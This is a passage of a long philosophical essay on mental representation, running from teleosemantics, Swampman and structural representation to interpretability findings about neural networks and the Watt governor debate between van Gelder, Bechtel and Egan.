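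More facts about frogs seem unlikely to end the dispute, because both sides agree about what sets off the signal, what the frog then does and why that helped its ancestors. Neander supports her answer by appealing to vision science, in which the brain works out visible features before invisible ones. Someone explaining why snapping kept frogs alive has more reason to mention food. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think that a frog's states may have no precise content. That seems reasonable for a frog, but it is much harder to accept for people, who can wonder whether a speck is a fly.

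*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposal so far is convincing, then offers its own. Millikan published *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* on the same subject in 2024, forty years after her first account.

### A man made by lightning

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman walks and talks just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But nothing about Swampman is the result of selection. If functions come from a history of selection, his heart isn't for pumping blood, and his brain states aren't about anything.

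Some of this is less strange than it sounds. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, because it didn't happen to him, and if he thinks he owns a house, he is wrong. Anyone persuaded by the Twin Earth story already accepts that two people can be alike inside but think about different things. But the teleosemanticist has to say that Swampman has no thoughts about anything, which is especially hard to believe if he is conscious. If he has an experience of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and such an experience seems to have content.

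To weaken the intuition, Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of your old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the fuel runs down. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though you would be tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases can't refute a theory of what content actually is, just as XYZ's looking like water doesn't make it water. They think we should judge the theory by how well it explains real animals.

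Nicholas Shea relies less on evolution. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he bases content on *task functions*. Roughly, these are outcomes that a system produces across a range of circumstances, and that it produces now because they had good results before. They can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or an outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content when Swampman first appears, but holds that they acquire it as he begins to act and learn from the results.

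If Swampman reaches for an apple, eats it, and keeps reaching for apples because that worked, the states that guide his hand can come to represent apples. Shea still has to say that Swampman's first sight of an apple represents nothing, even though it guides his hand just as well as later ones. That is easier to accept than denying that he could ever have thoughts.

The reply matters for Landau and Keren because a neural network has no evolutionary ancestors. Its states would have no more content than Swampman's if functions could come only from natural selection, but if learning can also provide them, training might give the network's activations content of their own.

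### Training in place of evolution

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve on the forum LessWrong, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research ("interp"), the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Steve explains the philosophical problem and John translates it.

John's example is a network that cleans up noisy images. Suppose it contains a pattern of activations for horses. Given a dim picture of a cow at night, the network produces this pattern and turns the blur into a horse. The pattern may still represent horses, and be wrong in this case. But a researcher who looks for a pattern that occurs if and only if there is a horse will reject this one, or conclude that it stands for a mixture of things.

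We could say the network is wrong because the picture shows a cow. Steve worries that this standard is ours, which would give the network only derived content. To have content of its own, the network would have to be wrong by some standard that doesn't depend on us.

According to teleosemantics, what a network's state is about depends on the history of its training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection. Training changes the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others, in ways that reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network is doing. A set of weights then has the function of doing whatever lowered the loss. Unlike evolution, in which mutations are random, training moves the weights directly towards a lower loss. But both processes meet the theory's requirement that a feature be there because of what features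 like it achieved.

John concludes that researchers would have to find out what training optimised a pattern to do, as well as what it does now. To see why, imagine three networks that learned to label animals and ended up with exactly the same weights. All of them respond to cows at night as they do to horses:

- The first network's training pictures included cows at night with the label "cow". Its response to them raised the loss, and training failed to remove it. This is a clear mistake.
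- A careless assistant labelled the second network's night cows "horse". Training rewarded the response, so "horse or cow at night" has a good claim to be the content.
- The third network never saw a cow at night during training.

You couldn't tell which network you had by examining the finished weights, but if teleosemantics is right, the two networks' states might still differ in content. John isn't sure it is right, and presents it as one way to deal with a kind of error that correlations don't account for.

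A commenter on the dialogue raises a problem that applies to the third network. If cows at night never came up, selection never worked against responding to them, so it's unclear why the response should count as a malfunction. A teleosemanticist can answer that we should ask what made the response useful when training strengthened it. In every such case, the picture showed a horse, and cows at night contributed nothing. But this answer revives the frog dispute, because all those pictures also contained a horse-like outline, and the network could respond to horses only through their outlines.

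The labels may help here, since the loss went down when the network agreed with people who were labelling horses and not outlines. John's image-cleaning network has no labels. Its loss depends only on how closely its output matches the original picture, so it's harder to say why the pattern should be about horses at all. (A similar question arises for language models, which learn from text.)

The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If a friend tells you that what you saw was a cow, and you stop making that mistake, your earlier response was a malfunction because learning was going to remove it. But this makes what you represent tonight depend on whether you meet your friend tomorrow. It also doesn't apply to a network whose weights never change after training.

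Another commenter doubts that networks contain a part with the function of detecting horses. Training affects how well the whole network does, and the network could recognise everything perfectly even if each part responded to an odd mix of things, such as horses, night cows, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as the parts together could tell things apart. Fodor made a similar objection about evolution, which he thought too coarse to shape individual mental representations. Training works at a finer grain than evolution because it adjusts every weight, but that doesn't guarantee that any one pattern has a function we could name.

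When a pattern seems to respond both to horses and to cows at night, the researcher's method of finding it may be at fault. The network may contain a better horse detector that the method missed, or later layers may correct the error before it affects the output.

### Could we do without history?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes a way to find errors in a trained network. Researchers describe the network's computation as a simple procedure with a few steps, then check whether changing the network's activations has the effects the procedure predicts. Suppose the procedure decides whether two shapes are the same, and the network follows it for nearly every pair. If the network labels one pair of different shapes "same", it is natural to say that it misrepresents them as the same.

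This gives us a reason to call something an error even if we don't know how the network learned. But it relies on comparing the network with a procedure it follows imperfectly. For the network that confuses cows and horses, "detect horses" fits most cases, and "detect horses, or cows at night" might fit all of them. To prefer the first description, we need to value simplicity over a perfect fit, or to know what the network is for.

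A reader of the forum dialogue instead proposes judging whether someone has correctly identified a horse by what the person goes on to predict. On this view, H is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions. If H occurs and you expect your torch to light up a horse, but you see a cow, then you were wrong, and that error doesn't depend on your ancestors. If you had thought you were equally likely to see brown fur or black and white patches, H might have meant "horse or cow at night".

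This deals well with the simplest version of the horse example. Two observers could have a state that occurs for the same 65 animals, and so shares the same number of bits with each candidate content, but differ in what they expect to see next. The reader also wants perceptions to be right or wrong about things that make no difference to survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. (Millikan has an answer to this, since she thinks that selection gave us general mechanisms for learning, which can acquire more specific functions as we use them.)

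It is less clear whether H is mistaken when predictions come in degrees. Suppose that whenever H occurs, you give a 92% chance to seeing a horse in the torchlight. Over the 65 animals, that's almost exactly right, since 60 of them are horses. If it was still a bad prediction on the five occasions when you saw a cow, H can be mistaken even though your expectations were as good as your evidence allowed. If it wasn't, H was never mistaken, and we again fail to count those five cases as errors.

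Predictions are internal states with contents too, so we can ask why your expectation of brown fur means "brown fur" and not "brown fur, or patches by torchlight". One way to stop the regress is to say that predictions are only about the observer's own future observations, which the brain can compare directly with what arrives. Another commenter tentatively accepts this, suggesting that they have no beliefs directly about the real world, and John says it is close to his own view. But then H is about what you would see, feel or hear in various circumstances, rather than about horses. This is close to the phenomenalists' account of tables.

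Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, try to explain representation through prediction while still allowing a state to be about an external object, such as a horse. They say a state represents something if the system takes that thing to have hidden properties and could discover that it doesn't have them. If you take a rope for a snake, you expect it to be able to move and bite, even if it's lying still. When you find that it can't, you discover your mistake. They think function alone is too weak a requirement. The intestines evolved to push food along, but nobody thinks they misrepresent a swallowed coin as food.

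They accept that many networks will fail their test. Suppose a network estimates a person's age from a photograph and does nothing else. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they say it makes no mistake from its own point of view, because it has correctly detected wrinkles and has no expectations that could be violated. The same would apply to a network that labels a cow at night "horse" and does nothing further. A teleosemanticist could still count that label as an error if training had penalised it. The test also seems too strict for simple animals. A frog that kept swallowing pellets and never learned from the mistake would represent nothing.

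## Is it enough for internal states to share the structure of the world?

Theories of *structural representation* start from the relations among many internal states, whereas the theories about horses and frogs start from what a single state is connected to. On a map, the mark for one town lies between the marks for two others because the town itself lies between the other two. According to these structural theories, some internal states represent in a similar way, because the relations among them mirror relations among outside things and the system uses that match.

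Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give four conditions that are together enough for this kind of representation:

- The relations among the internal states preserve some of the relations among the things.
- The match guides what the system does.
- The system can use the states "offline", when the things aren't currently affecting it, as in planning a route.
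- The system can detect that the match is poor and improve it.

### Place cells

The usual example comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fired mainly when the rat was in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers call these *place cells*, and the region where a cell fires its *place field*. They find them by recording from the brain of a freely moving rat and comparing each cell's firing with the rat's position. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, quote Kate Jeffery and colleagues, who say that a place cell fires in its place field whichever way the animal approaches, and whether the lights are on or off.

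The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats have something like a map, because they find their way about flexibly. In 1978, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that this *cognitive map* is in the hippocampus. According to Lee and Calder, the firing rates of cells there and the strength of the connections between them correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. The map isn't laid out like a paper one, though, since cells that are next to each other in the brain needn't have place fields that are next to each other in the maze.

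### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin object that a map is useful only to somebody who can read it. If we explain how a rat finds its way by saying that it has a map in its head, we seem to need something else in its head that reads the map and works out where to go. That reader would have the ability we were trying to explain. Guest and Martin, borrowing from Fred Dretske, compare this to a cake recipe that lists a smaller cake as an ingredient.

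They also think researchers confuse what needs explaining with what explains it. The observation that certain cells fire in certain places is striking, but we still have to explain it. Calling the cells a cognitive map may only give a new name to the hippocampus, or to the rat's ability to navigate.

Lee and Calder endorse the standard answer to the worry about a reader. The part of the brain that uses the map can be much less clever than the rat, and its own parts can be simpler still, until we reach parts that need no intelligence at all. Suppose activity spreads along the strongest connections from the cell for the rat's current location until it reaches the cell for the place where there was food. Some further mechanism could then steer the rat along the path the activity took, without anything in the process having to understand a map.

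But that only shows that such a mechanism is possible. Guest and Martin quote a 2017 review by Russell Epstein and colleagues, which says that a cognitive map would be useful only with a mechanism for connecting it to fixed features of the surroundings and another for planning routes. Guest and Martin say nobody has found either mechanism yet. Researchers have seen place cells fire in sequences that seem to run ahead of the rat, as if it were trying out a route, but critics doubt that the brain uses the sequences for this. Lee and Calder accept that more evidence is needed. So the objection gives us a reason to be careful in what we say about rats, but not to give up the idea of structural representation.

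Another objection is that the four conditions are too easy to meet. The strip of metal in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures, and the heating depends on that match. Marco Facchin argues that simple detectors like this, with a few additions, can meet all four conditions, although few people would say that they contain a map. Lee and Calder reply that these detectors and maps may differ only in degree, because a map that supports new routes preserves many more relations than a strip of metal does. They also think we could accept that some of these detectors represent things.

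### Newman's objection

Another difficulty is that a matching structure is extremely easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who thought we could know how things beyond our experience are arranged without knowing anything else about them. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) credits Russell with introducing *structural realism*, the view that science reveals only the structure of reality.

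Suppose a system has four internal states that form a chain in which *a* leads to *b*, *b* leads to *c*, and *c* leads to *d*. Any four objects, such as a teapot, the Moon, a bicycle and a turnip, can be put in 24 different orders. For each order, such as Moon, turnip, teapot, bicycle, we can define a different relation that holds only from each object to the next. Under that relation, the objects form a chain that matches the internal states exactly.

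Russell couldn't exclude a relation for being as arbitrary as one between the Moon and a turnip, because he had said that we know only the structure of the relations in the outside world, not what they are. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then the relation we defined exists as soon as the four objects do. So "the world has this structure" is true if the world contains at least four things, and false otherwise. A more complicated structure would only require more things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

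The objection is much weaker if we specify which relation we mean. Suppose four place cells have fields along a corridor, and the most strongly connected cells are those with neighbouring fields. There are again 24 ways to pair the four cells with the four stretches of corridor, but only two of them match strongly connected cells with adjacent stretches, the correct pairing and its mirror image. Finding that the cells match the corridor in this way is a real discovery about the rat.

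This match still doesn't show that the cells represent this corridor. They match it equally well back to front, and they also match every other corridor with four stretches and the rungs of a short ladder. Lee and Calder report that critics call this problem "massive indeterminacy".

Structure alone also gives the wrong account of mistakes. A rat moved to a new maze might keep using its map of the old one and run into walls. If a map were about whatever it matched best, the rat's map would still be an accurate map of the old maze, and the rat would have made no mistake in using it. To explain the error, Lee and Calder distinguish the map's *target*, the maze the rat is using it to get through, from its *content*, the arrangement it shows. The map is inaccurate because its content doesn't fit its target. But the new maze is the target because of how the rat is using the map, not because of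 the map's structure.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam used a similar idea against the much more general view that what we say and believe can be enough to settle what our words refer to.

A simple version swaps a cat and a teapot. Suppose we reinterpret "the cat" to refer to the teapot and "the teapot" to refer to the cat. We also reinterpret "is asleep" so that it applies to the teapot whenever the cat is asleep, and to the cat whenever the teapot is asleep (which never happens). "The cat is asleep" is now about the teapot, but it's true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every true sentence stays true. So knowing which sentences are true doesn't tell you which words refer to cats.

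Putnam's best-known version is the *model-theoretic argument*. It takes its name from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences can be true of different collections of objects. In outline:

1. Imagine an ideal theory of the world, which is consistent and passes every test we could ever give it.
2. If a theory in standard logic is consistent, there is some collection of objects, and some way of interpreting the theory's words, that makes all its sentences true.
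3. Suppose the theory describes infinitely many things, and that the world contains infinitely many things. Then we can choose a collection with exactly as many members as the world has.
4. We can therefore pair each member of the collection with one thing in the world, and reinterpret the theory's words so that they refer to the things in the world instead.
5. Under that interpretation, everything in the theory is true of the world.
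6. So an ideal theory could be false only if something rules out that interpretation.

Step 4 applies the trick we used on the teapot and the Moon to infinitely many objects. Putnam was arguing against realists who say that even an ideal theory might be false, for example because we are brains in vats. He thought these realists had no way to rule out the unwanted interpretation.

The argument applies to internal states as well as words if only their relations to one another determine what they stand for. You could assign each of the rat's place cells to a different object, then choose relations between the objects that match the relations between the cells.

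### Is the reply "just more theory"?

David Lewis answered that some interpretations are better than others, whatever we think about them. He made the same suggestion about the bubble puzzle. Being asleep is a more natural property than "being the teapot while the cat is asleep or the cat while the teapot is", so "asleep" refers to the natural one unless our use of the word rules that out. The same idea answers Newman's objection. The claim that a *natural* relation arranges four things in a chain implies more than that there are four things. But this answer wouldn't have helped Russell, because he would then have been claiming to know more about the relation than its structure.

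Other philosophers appeal to causal contact, as an externalist would to explain how Karl can think about stars. One of the rat's cells fires at the south end of the corridor and another at the north end, so the mirror-image pairing is wrong. The ladder is ruled out because the rat has had no contact with it. How the rat uses the cells also helps determine what they represent. A rat that treats strongly connected cells as a guide to neighbouring places gets to the food, and it wouldn't if the cells stood for a random assortment of objects.

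Putnam replied that all of these suggestions are *just more theory*. Suppose we say that a word refers to whatever causes us to use it in the right way. We can add that sentence to the ideal theory, but we can then reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with all the other words, so that the new sentence is also true under the unwanted interpretation. Adding a sentence about natural properties wouldn't help either, because we can reinterpret "natural".

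Lewis thought that this missed the point. He claimed that an interpretation is correct only if it really does assign natural properties to our words. He wasn't suggesting that we accept a sentence about natural properties and then look for an interpretation that makes it true. Similarly, if steel cables hold up a bridge, giving the words "steel cables" a new meaning won't make it fall.

This seems to be the right answer to Putnam's reply. It shows that a causal connection can settle what a word refers to without our first settling what "causal connection" refers to. But it only defends realism against an argument and doesn't prove that realism is true. Someone who doubts that there are definite causal connections independent of how we describe the world will say that the answer assumes what it is meant to show, and Putnam did think something like this.

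The answer also leaves open *which* causes matter, which was the difficulty with horses and cows at night. Some of the more natural candidates may be wrong. Properties from fundamental physics are probably more natural than "being a place where there was food", but a rat's brain is unlikely to represent them. Lee and Calder suggest that structure explains why certain states work like a map, and a theory of function, such as teleosemantics, explains what the map is of. If that's right, structural representation has to rely on one of the theories about horses and frogs rather than replace them.

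### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Researchers who study trained networks have run into a version of Newman's problem. To test whether a network follows a particular *algorithm*, or step-by-step procedure, they need a way to match its activations to the steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that researchers can always find a match if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be.

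Suppose we think a network decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike in the same way by following an algorithm that first checks whether the left pair match. We test this with an *alignment map*, a reversible rule that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to record whether the left pair match. We run the network on one set of shapes, replace the numbers that are supposed to record the match with those from a different set of shapes, convert everything back into activations, and let the network finish. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

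Because the test intervenes on the network, it looks like the kind of evidence that Level 3 requires. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem says that a perfect alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them all in a list, as we could with all finite pieces of text.
- Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
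- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network does the task correctly.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which means that the activations in every layer still contain enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough alignment map can therefore identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and produce activations that lead to the right answer. The network then seems to follow the algorithm even though the map is carrying it out. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model fits its examples so closely that it may be useless for anything else.

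They also tested whether such maps can be found in practice. In one experiment, a small network with three layers of 16 units received four short lists of numbers. It had to answer "true" if the first two lists were equal and the last two were equal, or if neither pair was equal, and "false" otherwise. After training, it was right more than 99% of the time. With *linear* maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the match with two plausible algorithms became much worse in the third layer. With more complicated maps, it was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps would therefore think they had discovered where the network does the computation, even though the difference between layers disappears with more powerful maps.

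They then tried the method on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complicated maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues found even more extreme results in language models. They used four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, which had to complete sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. If the sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave a mango to someone, the next name should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. Only the two largest models learned the task. But the complicated maps matched the algorithm to all four with 100% accuracy before any training, when none of the models could do the task.

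The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the perfect map. For one of the number-list algorithms, which begins by copying the whole first list, accuracy stayed at about 50% whatever kind of map Sutter and colleagues tried. They think their maps weren't powerful enough for this algorithm. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, which suggests it could memorise the answers but couldn't find a general rule.

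### What do we gain by restricting the map?

The obvious solution is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps rose at about the same time as the model learned the task, whereas the most complicated maps were almost perfect from the start. Linear maps therefore seem to be a better guide to what the model has learned.

But there is evidence that networks store some things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in their title is that if we insist on linear maps, we might miss something the network uses, and if we don't, we might find things that aren't there. They lean towards linear maps for the names, but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did,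 so even they may have added something that wasn't in the model.

Requiring the map to be linear has the same purpose as Lewis's restriction to natural relations, since both exclude matches that we could find in anything. Lewis thought that the world determines which relations are natural, but it's less clear what makes a linear map the right one for a network. One possible reason is that each layer of a typical network begins by computing fixed weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can easily use information in a linear form. The justification for the restriction would then be how the network uses information.

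Another solution is to test the map on new material. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but the names in them weren't. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest model with completely different names in the test. The complicated map now failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did fairly well. This seems a more promising way to tell a real match from an invented one, because we don't need to know in advance how the network stores information. But this is one experiment with one model and one simple task, and a map that worked for new names might still fail for a new kind of sentence.

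### Do different networks converge on one structure?

So far, we have compared a system's structure with that of something outside it. We can also compare two systems with each other. If networks with different designs and training end up with the same structure, that might be because they have all learned the structure of the world.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that larger and better networks increasingly recover a shared statistical model of events in the world, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of the things outside. Pictures and text are like those shadows because both depend on the same events.

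Huh and colleagues compare two networks by looking at which inputs produce similar activations in each. Suppose we have 1,001 pictures with captions. We give the pictures to a vision model and find the ten whose activations are closest to those for a photograph of a beach. We then give the captions to a language model and find the ten whose activations are closest to those for the beach caption. If four of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the score for the beach is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all the pictures.

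"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the internal states of models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another than those of weaker models were. It also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its internal states were to those of vision models, even though it had not been trained on images.

Their explanation is that every new task rules out some ways of organising information, because fewer ways work well for a thousand tasks than for one. A larger network is also more likely to be capable of the best solution, so two large networks are more likely to find the same one. They accept that this has a limit, because different sources carry different information. For example, you can feel the shape of a ball but not its colour.

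Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity go up with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. There are two reasons for this:

Each layer of a wide network computes many numbers for every input, so measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs give a positive score by chance. This score grows roughly in proportion to *d/n*, where *d* is the number of activations and *n* is the number of inputs. Counting shared neighbours is much safer, because two unrelated networks will on average share a proportion *k*/(*n* − 1) of each input's *k* nearest neighbours, however wide the networks are. In the example above, that is 10/1,000, or 1%.

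Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks give more chances of finding a high score, since two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs, so that the caption of the beach might go with a picture of a bus, and recalculated the scores each time. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced. The convergence in overall arrangement then largely disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

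This doesn't overturn Huh and colleagues' main comparisons, because those already counted shared nearest neighbours. But it makes the conclusion much more modest. Two maps could show the same towns as nearest to each other and still show the country with different shapes.

Other recent papers also give reasons for caution. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among networks that learn to predict what will happen in an environment, but finds limits that depend on how the networks are built. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results, that the results depend on the data used for comparison as well as on the networks, and that researchers haven't agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

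### What would convergence show?

Newman's objection doesn't make these results trivial. We could always find a way of pairing pictures with captions that made two networks look alike, but the researchers used the captions that came with the pictures instead of choosing a pairing to suit the networks. Gröger and colleagues also shuffled the captions, which is like trying some of the other orders of our four objects, and found that the real pairing fits better than shuffled ones usually do.

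The results, though, show that different networks have similar activations. Landau and Keren argue that this similarity can't settle what the activations represent. The disjunction problem remains, because two networks that both respond to cows at night as they do to horses would have similar activations whether the shared pattern meant "horse" or "horse or cow at night". They conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker explanation, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

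The networks might also agree because their training data have more in common than the world they describe. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they tend to find the same things interesting. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed convergence partly to the networks' data and training objectives.

Convergence is still some evidence that the networks' internal states reflect something outside them, since models of pictures and models of text are unlikely to converge by accident. But to find out what a shared pattern stands for, we would also need to know what it responds to and how the rest of the network uses it. Two networks could place exactly the same inputs close together and use that information in quite different ways, or one of them might not use it at all.

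## When does calling a state a representation explain anything?

When someone presses a doorbell, a current flows through a wire and the bell rings. The current varies reliably with the presses, and the bell depends on the current, so the system seems to use the information the current carries. But once you know that the button closes a circuit, being told that the current represents a visitor teaches you nothing more about how the bell works.

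In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey demanded that anyone who calls an internal state a representation show what it does *as* a representation. As Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Ramsey thinks a state has to satisfy a "job description" to count as one. The job must involve more than passing an effect along, because every link in a causal chain does that. This demand makes claim (b), that content explains behaviour, harder to defend. It is also hard to apply. *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) notes that it isn't clear what an explanation needs to be genuinely representational.

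### The centrifugal governor

A factory steam engine should run at a steady speed even when its load changes. James Watt achieved this with the centrifugal governor, a device millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on its end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

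We can work out how high the arms stand at a steady speed if we ignore their weight and treat them as hinged at the centre of the spindle. Suppose an arm of length l makes an angle θ with the vertical, and the spindle turns at ω radians a second. The ball, of mass m, moves in a circle of radius l sin θ. The upward part of the arm's pull T has to balance the ball's weight, and the sideways part has to keep the ball in its circle:

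T cos θ = mg

T sin θ = mω² l sin θ

When the arms are raised, the second equation gives T = mω²l. Putting this into the first gives

cos θ = g / (lω²).

So arms 0.5 m long stand at about 38 degrees at 5 radians a second and about 57 degrees at 6. Below about 4.4 radians a second they hang straight down, because the formula would require a cosine greater than 1.

When the speed is changing, we need an equation for how the arms move:

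d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The three terms on the right describe the outward swing, gravity and friction. Another equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the load and with the valve, whose opening depends on θ. If we solve the two together, we can predict whether the engine will settle smoothly or overshoot when the factory starts another machine. The equations have terms for angles, speeds and forces, but not for what anything represents.

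In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, to argue that cognition might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. The computer needs an internal number that stands for the speed. Van Gelder thought the governor does the same job without one, and that minds may be more like the governor than the computer.

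### Does the arm angle stand in for speed?

The obvious objection is that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder accepted that a representation stands in for something and so helps a system behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the arm angle does this. Bechtel answers his reasons one by one in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder points out that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word, because the connection between the angle of the arms and the speed of the flywheel is so easy to see. The flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different physical principles, and the flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly. Watt therefore added the arms, which turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. If someone didn't understand the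 governor, the first thing to explain would be how the angle registers the speed.

Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation, and that there isn't even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians a second, the arms stay for a moment at about 38 degrees, the angle that matches 5. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, but says that here the valve also uses the angle. He thinks the lag only shows that the angle can partly misrepresent the speed, as we should expect of a representation.

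Van Gelder's deepest reason for denying that the arm angle of a Watt governor represents the engine's speed was that the angle and the speed continually determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also helps to change. A driver's reading of the speedometer, for example, can lead the driver to slow down.

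Bechtel seems right about the lag and the mutual influence, but he probably hasn't met Ramsey's demand. His account explains why the valve closes when the engine speeds up (the speed moves the arms, and the arms move the valve) and why Watt put the arms there. A similar account could be given of the doorbell, since somebody installed the wire to turn a press into something that would work the bell.

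The answer affects what van Gelder can conclude about minds. If the angle represents the speed, then a brain that worked like a governor would still contain representations. Van Gelder and other cognitive scientists would then be disagreeing about whether the format of representations is continuously changing quantities or sentence-like symbols, which is roughly how Bechtel sees it. If the angle doesn't represent the speed, then a system can adjust itself precisely to something without representing it, and we can't infer that an animal has representations just because it copes well with its surroundings.

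Neither answer would tell us much about planning a trip to another city. The governor is connected to the engine the whole time, whereas a planner has to take account of things that aren't present. Bechtel mentions that other philosophers think such planning requires higher-level representations, but he defends only the simpler kind.

### Edges, shadows and "edgedows"

Suppose we took the governor to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. At 5 radians a second, the arms would stand at about 83 degrees, as they would on Earth at about 12 radians a second, and the valve would close too far. The equation for the arms explains this once we put in the Moon's value for g, even if we never say that the angle now misrepresents the speed. It seems natural to call the result a mistake mainly because we wanted the engine to run faster.

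Egan takes a similar view of content in cognitive science. Her 2014 paper on mental content discusses Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for objects. On this theory, the brain works out where the hand and the object are, subtracts the hand's position from the object's, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. If your hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (30, 25), in centimetres, the difference is (20, 5). A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and some buried treasure relative to the home port could plot a course with the same subtraction.

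The theory therefore treats the internal states as standing for the numbers in a calculation. Egan calls this *mathematical content* and thinks a computational theory needs it. *Cognitive content* is what the calculation is about in a particular use, such as hands and cups. She thinks this belongs only to the gloss on the theory, which connects the calculation to our original question of how people pick things up.

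She illustrates how we choose cognitive contents with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects, so a textbook says they represent edges. On a version of Twin Earth where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows instead, which helps the animals there see. A publisher who wants to sell one textbook on both planets asks for a new edition, which says the states represent "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Sales fall because readers now need an appendix explaining how representing edgedows helps anyone see objects such as tables.

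Egan thinks "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and that the first edition was better only because it answered its readers' questions more directly. She treats error the same way. When Visua responds to a shadow on Earth as it usually does to an edge, it may be calculating perfectly. We say it misrepresents the shadow because the calculation failed to help the animal see what is where, which is the ability we set out to explain.

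Egan's view is less extreme than Noam Chomsky's. He holds that it is meaningless to ask whether a frog's state represents a fly or a moving dot, and that calling it a "representation of" something is just informal talk. Egan answers that we need such talk to show that a theory has explained an ability like seeing, which we already think of as something that can go well or badly. She takes the same view in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, where she denies that a state must have some special relation to the world before we can call it a representation.

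One worry about this account is that somebody has to supply the gloss. If the content of your brain states depends on what theorists find useful, what gives the theorists' own thoughts their content? Egan replies, in effect, that a theory meant to explain how meaning arises shouldn't start by assuming states that already have it. That's a reasonable rule, but it doesn't explain where the theorists' thoughts get their content, and she doesn't claim that cognitive science has fully explained this yet.

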